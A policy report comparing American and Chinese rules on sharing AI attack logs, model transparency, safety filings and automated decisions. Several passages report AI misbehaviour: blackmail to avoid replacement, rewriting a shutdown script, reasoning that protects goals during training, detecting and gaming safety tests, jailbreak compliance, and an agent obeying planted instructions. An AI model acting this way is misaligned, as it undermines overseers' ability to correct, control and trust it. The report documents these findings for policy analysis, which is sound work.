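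The United States has no comparable federal rule. Courts are deciding case by case when developers may train on copyrighted work. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative models. American developers can therefore train on material that a Chinese developer would have to discard, and a shared training set would have to satisfy the stricter Chinese rule.

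Hardly anyone proposes a shared training set for safety work. Comparing the filters that remove pathogen designs from training data would be more realistic, and might serve the aims of the IDAIS London statement. Those filters contain no personal data, so privacy law would not block the exchange. Companies might still refuse, either to protect trade secrets or because a good filter is also a list of the most dangerous material.

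A model can also contain personal data. The Justice Department gives the example of a chatbot trained on Americans' bulk health data that can reproduce those records when prompted in the right way. If its American developer knows or should know this, selling subscriptions to users in China counts as selling them the records. An American lab that charged Chinese testers for access to such a model could fall under the same prohibition. Free access would be safer, and it would be better still to stop the model from reproducing the records before giving testers access.

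### An attack log with 120,000 accounts

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent attacks a group of clinics and payment companies, and a lab in one country reconstructs what it did. The lab wants to send the log of the attack to a lab in the other country so that both can work out how the agent got in. The log contains usernames and email addresses for 120,000 people, and health or financial details for 12,000 of them. Everyone in it lives in the sending lab's country, and the sending lab has exported no other personal data this year.

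To send the information to San Francisco, the Shanghai lab first needs a legal ground for sharing it. It could hardly collect consent from 120,000 victims, so it would probably rely on a legal duty or an emergency. The transfer requirements then depend on how many people's data it sends and how sensitive the data is. For the 108,000 people with only account details, a standard contract would be enough, but the 12,000 with sensitive details exceed the limit of 10,000, so the whole transfer needs a security assessment.

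Under its 2022 procedure, the Cyberspace Administration of China has 5 working days to check an application to send data abroad, 7 to accept it and 45 to assess it. The total is 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks, and officials can extend it. Data about an attack would be out of date by then.

The lab could try to use the emergency exemption. Its argument would be strong if the agent were still emptying bank accounts and the San Francisco lab could help stop it, but weak if the two labs only wanted to study the attack afterwards. The exemption also requires that sending the personal information be really necessary, and an official may ask why the San Francisco lab needs people's medical diagnoses to fix a security hole.

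Deleting details would help the lab more than arguing about exemptions. If it removed the health and financial details of 2,001 people, the log would still hold such details for 9,999 people, and the lab could use a standard contract. If it removed all the sensitive details, it would still need the contract, because the log covers 120,000 accounts and the limit is 100,000. To need none of the three routes, it would also have to delete 20,001 accounts. Sending the log in two halves would not help, because the regulator adds up everything the company has exported that year.

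But none of this deals with important data. A log that shows exactly how to get into a hospital network could help the next attacker, and officials might well classify it as important. A separate 2021 Chinese rule forbids giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If the agent used a flaw that nobody had reported, this rule might prevent the lab from sharing the most valuable part of the log abroad, even with every name removed.

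The American file is bulk data because it has more than 100,000 linked identifiers. If the San Francisco lab sends it to the Shanghai lab for free as part of a joint study, the arrangement most resembles the Justice Department's example of unpaid researchers, and the rule probably doesn't apply. If the Shanghai lab pays for the file, the rule forbids the transfer. If the San Francisco lab hires the Shanghai lab to analyse it, that is a vendor agreement, and the security requirements would prevent the Shanghai lab from seeing the records it was hired to examine.

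It is harder to judge whether the rule applies when both sides provide data. The academics in the example exchange data and still fall outside the rule, but a contract between two companies to trade attack logs looks more commercial. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few company lawyers would rely on an example about a journal article. A careful company would ask the department for an advisory opinion or a licence, which would slow the transfer.

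Other American laws could still stop the free transfer. Federal health-privacy law might forbid the lab from passing on patient records it got from a clinic, and its contracts with the payment companies might also forbid the transfer. Sending the data back from China would be easier because Chinese rules exempt foreign personal data that a company processes in China and then sends abroad, provided it adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

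The answers change with the contents of the file and the people who send and receive it:

| Version of the log | Shanghai to San Francisco | San Francisco to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, sent free by the lab | Delayed by an assessment, unless officials accept an emergency | Probably outside the Justice Department's rule, but health law or contracts may forbid it |
| Complete, sold | Same assessment | Forbidden |
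| Complete, with names replaced by codes | Usually the same assessment | No change |
| All records about people deleted | No personal-data rules, but officials may call it important data | Outside the Justice Department's rule |
| Complete, sent by the government | Officials decide | Exempt from the Justice Department's rule |
| Complete, sent to the other country's police | Forbidden without approval | Free sharing probably outside the rule; legal-assistance treaty requests exempt |

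### Take the people out, or send it through the government

Replacing names with codes would do little to ease the limits in either direction. Under Chinese law, information stops being personal only when nobody can identify the person from it or reverse the process. A coded file therefore remains personal information if a list links the codes to names. But a lab that anonymised the 12,000 health and financial records to that standard could take them out of the count.

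The United States is stricter than China about anonymised data, even though China has a detailed privacy law and the United States has no general one. The American rule covers bulk data even if a company has anonymised or encrypted it, and Georgia Tech advises its researchers that there are no exceptions. The 12,000 records would exceed the 10,000 limit even without names, so selling them would still be illegal. The Justice Department argues that a buyer can often identify people by combining anonymous datasets, and that even a truly anonymous dataset can reveal a weakness in a population.

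Deleting the records is different from disguising them, because once all the records about people are gone, neither the American data rule nor China's personal-data rules apply. Defenders can still get most of what they need from the attack log, since the sequence of commands, the software that failed, the tools the agent used and the moment when somebody could have stopped it don't describe the patients. The sender would lose some information, such as which accounts the attacker had taken over, but could usually describe it in general terms.

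A log with personal names removed might still contain working attack code. American export controls cover some hacking tools, but not technical information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident. China's rules on important data and undisclosed flaws would still apply. Both governments worry about helping an attacker, which is a better reason to withhold material than privacy, since names can be removed.

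Sending the log through the US government would remove the main American obstacle, the Justice Department's rule. The rule exempts official business, so a federal testing centre such as CAISI could pass the complete file to its Chinese counterpart, although privacy and secrecy rules for federal records would still apply. A private lab could use the same exemption if it acted under an agreement with the government that covered the transfer. In one of the department's examples, a federal grant that pays only for laboratory equipment does not cover a later decision to share genetic data with a foreign laboratory. CAISI's testing agreements with American developers would therefore exempt them only if the agreements authorised sending data to China.

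The Chinese government has no such blanket exemption. The 2021 privacy law applies to state bodies too, and requires them to carry out a security assessment before they send personal information abroad. In practice, the state would be reviewing itself, so its leaders could get the transfer approved if they wanted to share the log, or have officials say that the assessment was still under way if they didn't.

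The outright bans are fairly narrow. An American can't sell bulk data to a Chinese buyer, and a person in China can't hand an undisclosed flaw to an outsider abroad. The ban on giving data to foreign police allows it with permission, and the security assessment mainly causes delay. Most of the rest depends on officials' judgement. Sacks and colleagues expect Chinese regulators to have "ample space to explore their own interpretations" of important data, and American officials can license a deal that the rule would otherwise forbid.

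Unclear rules on important data can stop more sharing than their text requires. A Chinese researcher who guesses wrong about what counts as important data could face a fine, or a harsher penalty under the anti-espionage law, which legislators widened in 2023 to cover data related to national security. The same researcher is unlikely to be punished for staying silent. The lost sharing would be hard to prove afterwards, because there would be no record of warnings that nobody sent.

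### What each government fears

The Justice Department says that China and the other countries on its list could use bulk data to track soldiers, intimidate dissidents and find Americans to blackmail, and that AI makes all of this easier. It has good evidence that the data is easy to get. In a 2024 investigation cited by the department, the magazine *WIRED* obtained phone-location data from an American broker and found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. This shows what any buyer could learn, but not that China had bought the data.

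In another of the department's examples, an American self-driving-car business licenses its cars' location records to its parent company in a country of concern to help train AI. The rule forbids this, so it protects an American commercial advantage as well as American drivers, whether or not the department intended it to.

When President Biden signed the order behind the rule in February 2024, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and discriminating against China. The charge of discrimination is true, since the rule names China, but the Justice Department would reply that it named the countries it considers dangerous. A better Chinese complaint is that American agencies also buy commercial data, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report it declassified in 2023.

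China says its data rules are meant to protect citizens' information, safeguard national security, and keep foreign courts from obtaining Chinese companies' files. The government took the last two concerns seriously enough to investigate the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York in 2021. Beijing has since decided that it went too far in some respects. Sacks and colleagues report that Hong Yanqing, a law professor with long experience of Chinese cyber policy, interpreted the 2024 changes as an effort to "rebalance" security and the economy.

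Americans complain that China's data rules are vague and cause delays. For years, companies had to protect "important data" without a clear definition of the term, so they sometimes kept data in China as a precaution. The 2024 changes help smaller firms most. A popular Chinese app can easily pass a million users, so its owner still needs an assessment for any large transfer.

Each side also says that the other's companies cannot protect data from their own government, and each is right to a considerable extent. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies collect data for an investigation. The Justice Department's rule therefore denies the exemption for ordinary office business to an American company that opens its database to a Chinese subsidiary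 so that the subsidiary can obey an intelligence request.

American law also gives the US government considerable access to data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid legal order can require an American technology company to hand over data it stores abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, authorised agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Chinese patients would therefore have reason to worry if their records were stored on a server in California.

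An American company can challenge a government order for data before an independent judge, and some have done so publicly, while a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the security services. This difference matters more to the companies than to foreigners whose data they hold, because American courts protect people abroad much less than they protect Americans.

The way both governments handle undisclosed software flaws adds to the suspicion. China's 2021 rule also requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, and American security specialists fear that Chinese intelligence uses some of these reports before the flaws are fixed. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, under a review process that the White House published in 2017. Anyone who sends an attack log from one country to the other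 has to assume that the receiving government may read it and may be more interested in exploiting the flaw than in fixing it.

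## Who gets to see how an AI system works?

An attack log describes one event. To judge whether it could happen again, people in the other country would also want to know what the developer trained the model on, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. This kind of disclosure is called algorithmic transparency. It can serve the state, the public or outside testers. The explanations owed to people affected by a decision are a separate issue.

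China's regulators collect a great deal of information about AI services and publish little of it. In the United States, the largest developers publish long safety reports, but officials learn little beyond what those reports contain unless a company volunteers it. Chinese companies often publish the models themselves, though, so an American tester can examine a leading Chinese model far more closely than a Chinese tester can examine an American one.

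### What Chinese officials receive

China started with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or products that a user sees. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies must file with the internet regulator, the CAC, any such algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They have ten working days after launch to do this, according to DigiChina's translation of the rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and the text they propose to make public.

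Companies must disclose more in the filing form than the rules suggest. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied screenshots in the registry's user manual. They found that companies must name each dataset they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The registry did not appear to give officials access to the companies' code, as some observers had assumed it did. Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received. At one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly resorted to metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

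Officials scrutinize generative AI much more closely. The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing for any generative service that could sway public opinion, which covers practically every public chatbot. On paper, the filing follows the 2022 procedure. But Chinese lawyers interviewed in 2024 by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* described two parallel systems in practice. They said algorithm filing was largely a formality, while model filing could involve several rounds of official testing before launch.

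Guangzhou's city government has published a guide for companies that lists what a model filing contains, including:

- a description of the training data and of how the model works;
- a security assessment report;
- the rules for the workers who label training data;
- the keywords the service blocks and the questions the company used to test it;
- test accounts for the regulator, with and without the company's extra content filters.

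The unfiltered account is the most useful item for safety because it lets officials see the model's answers without any screening. The CAC's provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national office, which reviews everything again and issues a filing number.

Much of this effort goes into political content. The lawyers agreed that the tests centred on content security, although the CAC does not publish what it tests. TC260's 2024 standard called for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026).

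Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan thought the CAC had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding its acceptance until it was satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, though this may take months. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed.

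The CAC keeps its powers after an AI service launches. Under the 2023 measures, inspectors can require a company to explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and to provide technical help and data. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI developers.

But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train its strongest model and use it internally for months without filing anything. The measures also don't clearly require approval to publish a model's weights, though a company must file any public chatbot it runs on that model. The system is therefore less suited to dangers that arise inside a lab or after someone downloads the weights.

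Chinese incident reporting has a similar gap. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. These rules are meant for events such as hacked networks and leaked data, and would not obviously cover a model that deceived its developers in a test.

A planned AI law may go further. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up the law and that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'"). The article does not specify whether they would disclose these to the public or only to the government, which would matter a great deal in China.

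### What American officials receive

The closest American equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to companies that train very large models, whether or not they offer a chatbot.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
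|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers above the same thresholds |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar documents |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours |
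| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also places lighter duties on smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold. The law does not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese company as rich as Alibaba could fall under it by training a large enough model. Collecting a fine could be difficult, though, if the company had only posted weights online.

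California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Under the law, serious incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The summaries cover the period before release, when Chinese officials may see nothing.

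California officials otherwise receive much less than the CAC. A developer does not have to give them a test account or a list of its training datasets, and they cannot hold up a release. They can, however, punish a company for breaking its own published safety framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but a company that wrote a vague framework faces less risk of punishment.

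Illinois has joined the two states with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which was signed in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

Federal officials, including CAISI's testers, need the companies' consent for access. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its testers therefore see much the same thing as a Chinese official with an unfiltered account, but the two look for different dangers.

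In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's tests had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's findings on unreleased models mostly stay private, but the public learned about these flaws because OpenAI chose to describe them.

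### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress can override state laws, a power known in American law as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law to override state AI rules.

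Federal proposals differ on how much oversight AI developers should face. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to submit to Energy Department tests before release. Such a law would give the federal government a view of models closer to the one the CAC has. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and avoid creating a new federal regulator. A law based on those recommendations could remove the duty to publish safety reports, and readers everywhere, including in China, would no longer be guaranteed access to them.

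### What the public can read

China's public registry lists many AI services but gives little information about them. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model already filed by someone else. Registration is simpler than filing and does not require a security assessment report.

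Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* puts the total at only 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts it at 748 a year later. The CAC therefore accepted more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. It does not publish how many applicants gave up or are still waiting, so outsiders cannot work out how hard the test is to pass.

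Applications in China must display the name of the AI model they use and its filing or registration number, but users can't look up the security assessment behind that number. The older algorithm registry publishes short descriptions, but Sheehan and Du found them nearly useless. For example, Weibo, a large social media platform, gave a mostly predictable explanation of its list of popular searches: it adds up measures of searching, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

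Companies also publish their own explanations. DeepSeek has a document for users that explains the basic principles of its models and how it trains them. It presents this information as part of users' right to know. The document is helpful background for beginners, but a general explanation of training isn't enough to determine whether a particular model is safe.

Under China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, companies must put visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These labels help people spot a fake video and help officials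 trace it, but they contain no information about the model's abilities.

Published safety tests are rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine had one by launch. The percentage probably overstates the problem a little, since the 857 must include many minor versions. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Even so, someone choosing among these models would usually have had no safety results to read.

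American developers publish much more. A system card is a report that a company releases with a new model, covering how it tested the model and what went wrong. The longest run to hundreds of pages, and some findings are unflattering. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test that gave the model fictional information that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

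The developer writes its own system card, chooses most of the tests and decides how much to reveal about them. Reports have also come late. In spring 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could start using the model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new frontier model, and to state whether outside evaluators took part. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

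### What outsiders can test for themselves

The leading Chinese developers often release open-weight models. A tester with enough computing power can repeat a test on such a model thousands of times, or retrain it to see which abilities its safeguards suppress. The leading American models are closed, so most testers can only send them questions and read the replies. Testers may not see how the model reached an answer, because companies such as OpenAI show users only a summary of its reasoning, partly to prevent distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

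CAISI took advantage of this openness in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. Besides the political answers described earlier, its main findings were about security:

- With a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison.
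- An AI agent built on the same model was on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in its material, for example to send out phishing emails.
- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The figures are alarming for anyone who wants to build a product on those DeepSeek models, but it is harder to say what they mean for China. Only one of the four American models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had open weights. CAISI did not include other countries' open models, so readers could not tell whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. Eric Hartford, who develops modified versions of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware, although officials presented the models as a security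 threat. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's figures may be accurate, but it is not a neutral judge of DeepSeek because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI.

In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Some of the questions were not public, which prevents developers from training a model on the answers but also means critics can't repeat the full test. If CAISI were willing to share the questions, a Chinese laboratory could run them on the same weights and settle many disputes over the results.

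Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Both figures reflect real use, since people who use DeepSeek's website get the safeguards, while people who download a model get only the weights. Anyone who compares a Chinese model without safeguards to an American one with them may therefore mistake the effect of the safeguards for a difference between the models.

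Outsiders have also found less obvious behaviour that a registry entry could not have revealed. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a safety lab, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, about a model from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals, because a model that behaves strategically in training may hide what its developers need to correct.

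But tests by outsiders are becoming less reliable in one respect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models are increasingly able to detect tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, stated in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could also detect tests. Testers in both countries have this problem, and access to the weights makes it easier to study but does not solve it.

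Open weights also don't give a tester a list of the training data or show which warnings the developer received before release. The same access that helps an honest tester also helps an attacker, since either can remove the safeguards. Chinese models have a wide reach. Research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Hugging Face, cited by ifeng, put their share of global open-model downloads at 17.1%, ahead of the American share of 15.8%.

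### DeepSeek's new rule for releasing weights

DeepSeek has begun to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate risk. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models to face stricter review"), explains that the company will test, without the safeguards of its online service, every model it plans to release openly. Approval to offer a model online will no longer be enough to publish its weights.

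The company will sort each model into one of three levels for each type of risk:

- **L1:** less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish it after the normal safety assessment.
- **L2:** at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but short of the best closed ones. It needs further analysis, stronger safeguards and the approval of the company's ethics committee.
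- **L3:** as capable as the best closed models, or more so. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

This is a sensible way to measure how much danger a release adds, since a model weaker than one already online gives attackers little new. But the baseline shifts as other companies release models. If a competitor recklessly released a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one from DeepSeek might soon face a lighter review. DeepSeek's own committee also makes the decision, and Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy still improves transparency, because outsiders now know which questions to ask about DeepSeek's next model.

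### Two models compared

DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model released in November 2026, make a fairly typical comparison. The first row assumes that DeepSeek offers V4 Pro in a public chatbot and filed it in the usual way.

| Who is asking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator at home | Training data sources, blocked keywords, test questions, a self-assessment, and accounts with and without filters | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks for California; for CAISI, whatever Anthropic agrees to show |
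| A citizen at home | A filing number, a general explanation of how the company trains its models, and the weights | The system card and the company's safety framework, but no weights |
| A tester in the other country | Can download, run and alter the model, but cannot see the training data | Can read the system card; Anthropic does not offer the model in China |

Anthropic also refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A Chinese tester who follows the rules must therefore rely largely on what Anthropic has written about its own model. Chinese companies, which Americans criticise for secrecy, guard their documentation more closely than their models, while American companies do nearly the opposite.

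### What the two sides could exchange without new law

The easiest place to start is with published documents, such as system cards, safety frameworks, Chinese standards and DeepSeek's policy. Translation is sometimes the main obstacle to reading them. TC260 posted the national safety standard for generative AI in June 2025, and CSET dates its English translation to May 2026. Officials could exchange such texts as they are published and explain anything the other side finds unclear.

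They could also exchange results on open-weight models. CAISI could send DeepSeek the transcripts from its evaluation so the company could check them and fix the model. Chinese law probably allows a tester in China to do the same for an American company, because the 2021 rule on undisclosed software flaws lets people report them to the product's maker. It is unclear whether a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards counts as a flaw under that rule, but telling the maker would be allowed either way. Limits on data transfers would still apply to transcripts containing real people's data.

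The regulators could also compare blank forms and general test designs. An American official who saw the CAC's full questionnaire would learn which dangers Chinese companies have to consider, without seeing any company's answers. Shared methods for running the tests would take more work.

Completed filings are much harder to share. China's 2022 rules forbid inspectors to disclose trade secrets they learn, and the 2023 measures contain a similar duty. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. The simplest solution is to ask the company, since an American or Chinese developer can usually release its own safety findings if it removes the sensitive parts. But a company's consent would not override export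 controls or China's rules on important data.

Anthropic or OpenAI could also correct the imbalance in testing by inviting a few Chinese specialists to question a closed model under supervision, perhaps in a third country, without handing over its weights. The company would first have to change its policy and check the export rules, and it would want assurance that the visitors weren't collecting the model's answers to train another model.

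## What protection do people have against automated decisions?

Automated decision-making means using software to evaluate people or decide matters that affect them, with little or no human judgement. Companies write system cards and regulatory filings for experts and officials, but someone refused a loan or job by a model needs a reason, a chance to correct mistakes, and a person with the power to change the result.

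China has a national rule on automated decisions, set out in one article of its privacy law. The United States has no general rule, so protection depends on what the decision concerns and where the person lives. Chinese borrowers have broader rights on paper, but American lenders have more specific duties, which borrowers there have a better chance of enforcing. Chinese people have much weaker protection against their own government, although the single national "citizen score" described in Western reporting does not exist.

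### Article 24, clause by clause

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies when an organisation uses personal information to make automated decisions. Article 73 defines these as decisions made by programs that automatically evaluate someone's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, according to the translation in China Briefing's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

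The opening paragraph of Article 24 requires transparent decisions and fair, impartial results. It also bars companies from setting unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. The Chinese nickname for this practice is "killing regulars with big data" (大数据杀熟, *dashuju shashu*), because a loyal customer who seldom compares prices may pay more than a newcomer. The word "unreasonable" leaves room for ordinary discounts, such as a first-order coupon. A more precise State Council regulation, in force since July 2024, bars businesses from secretly charging consumers different prices for the same product on the same terms. American federal law has no equivalent. New York requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the businesses may still charge that price.

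A company that automatically targets people with marketing or pushed content must also offer them a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.

If an automated decision, such as a loan rejection, may significantly affect a person's rights and interests, the article's last paragraph lets that person ask for an explanation and refuse a decision that the company makes by automated means alone. The English text in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) does not specify what an explanation must contain, how soon the company must give it or which effects are significant. A bank could perhaps avoid the right to refuse by having an employee click "confirm" on every rejection, because the article doesn't say how carefully the employee must consider it. An applicant who refuses an automated rejection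 gets, at best, a decision by a person, who might be looking at the same score.

Other articles make these rights somewhat easier to use. Article 50 requires a company that turns down a request to give its reasons, and it allows the person to sue. Article 69 makes a company liable for damage caused by its handling of personal information unless it can prove that it was not at fault, which helps a customer who cannot inspect the model.

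Article 55 requires a company to assess the impact before using personal information for automated decisions. The company must consider whether its purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how people could be affected, and whether its safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years, but these articles don't require it to show the report to anyone affected. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), a national standard on the security of such decisions, has been in force since October 2025 but is only recommended.

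### Feeds, delivery riders and enforcement

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe them. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights, the company must explain it and accept liability (Baker McKenzie, *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, 2025).

The same rules protect workers whose jobs are assigned through an app. A platform must respect their rights to pay, rest and holidays when its algorithm assigns jobs, calculates earnings or imposes penalties. Chinese officials had food-delivery riders particularly in mind. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how riders hurried to avoid fines, which generated data showing that faster deliveries were possible. The system then shortened everyone's deadlines, and riders ran red lights to meet them. In July 2021 seven agencies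 told the platforms to stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times.

In the best-known court case, a high-tier customer of the travel company Ctrip paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that the hotel itself listed at about 1,378. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded her a refund and three times the difference. But the judges treated the case as consumer fraud, and the privacy law was not yet in force. There seems to be no similarly prominent case in which a borrower used Article 24 to overturn a loan refusal.

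Chinese regulators have relied more on campaigns. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the CAC and three other agencies made platforms check their own algorithms for addictive feeds, price discrimination and excessive pressure on delivery riders. Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, then promised to stop docking riders' pay for late deliveries. A campaign like this can improve conditions for millions of workers within months, which no American agency could easily do, but it gives a rider very little help in contesting a specific penalty.

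### American credit law

Americans' rights are firmest in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must normally tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, prohibits uninformative reasons, such as saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

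Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

A complex credit model produces a score without reasons, so lenders have to calculate the reasons separately. A common method compares the applicant with a reference applicant and measures how many points each difference accounts for. If high card balances lowered the score by 40 points and a short credit history lowered it by 15, the lender reports the balances first. The reasons are approximate because a different reference applicant could change their order.

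The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer lending agency, used to warn lenders against using this complexity as an excuse. It said in a circular that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal (CFPB, 2023). The agency has since withdrawn that circular, one of 67 cancelled documents listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* marks an earlier circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

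Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it. Lawyers can also still use the withdrawn guidance in consumer lawsuits (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). But lenders have less reason to expect the federal government to check whether they comply.

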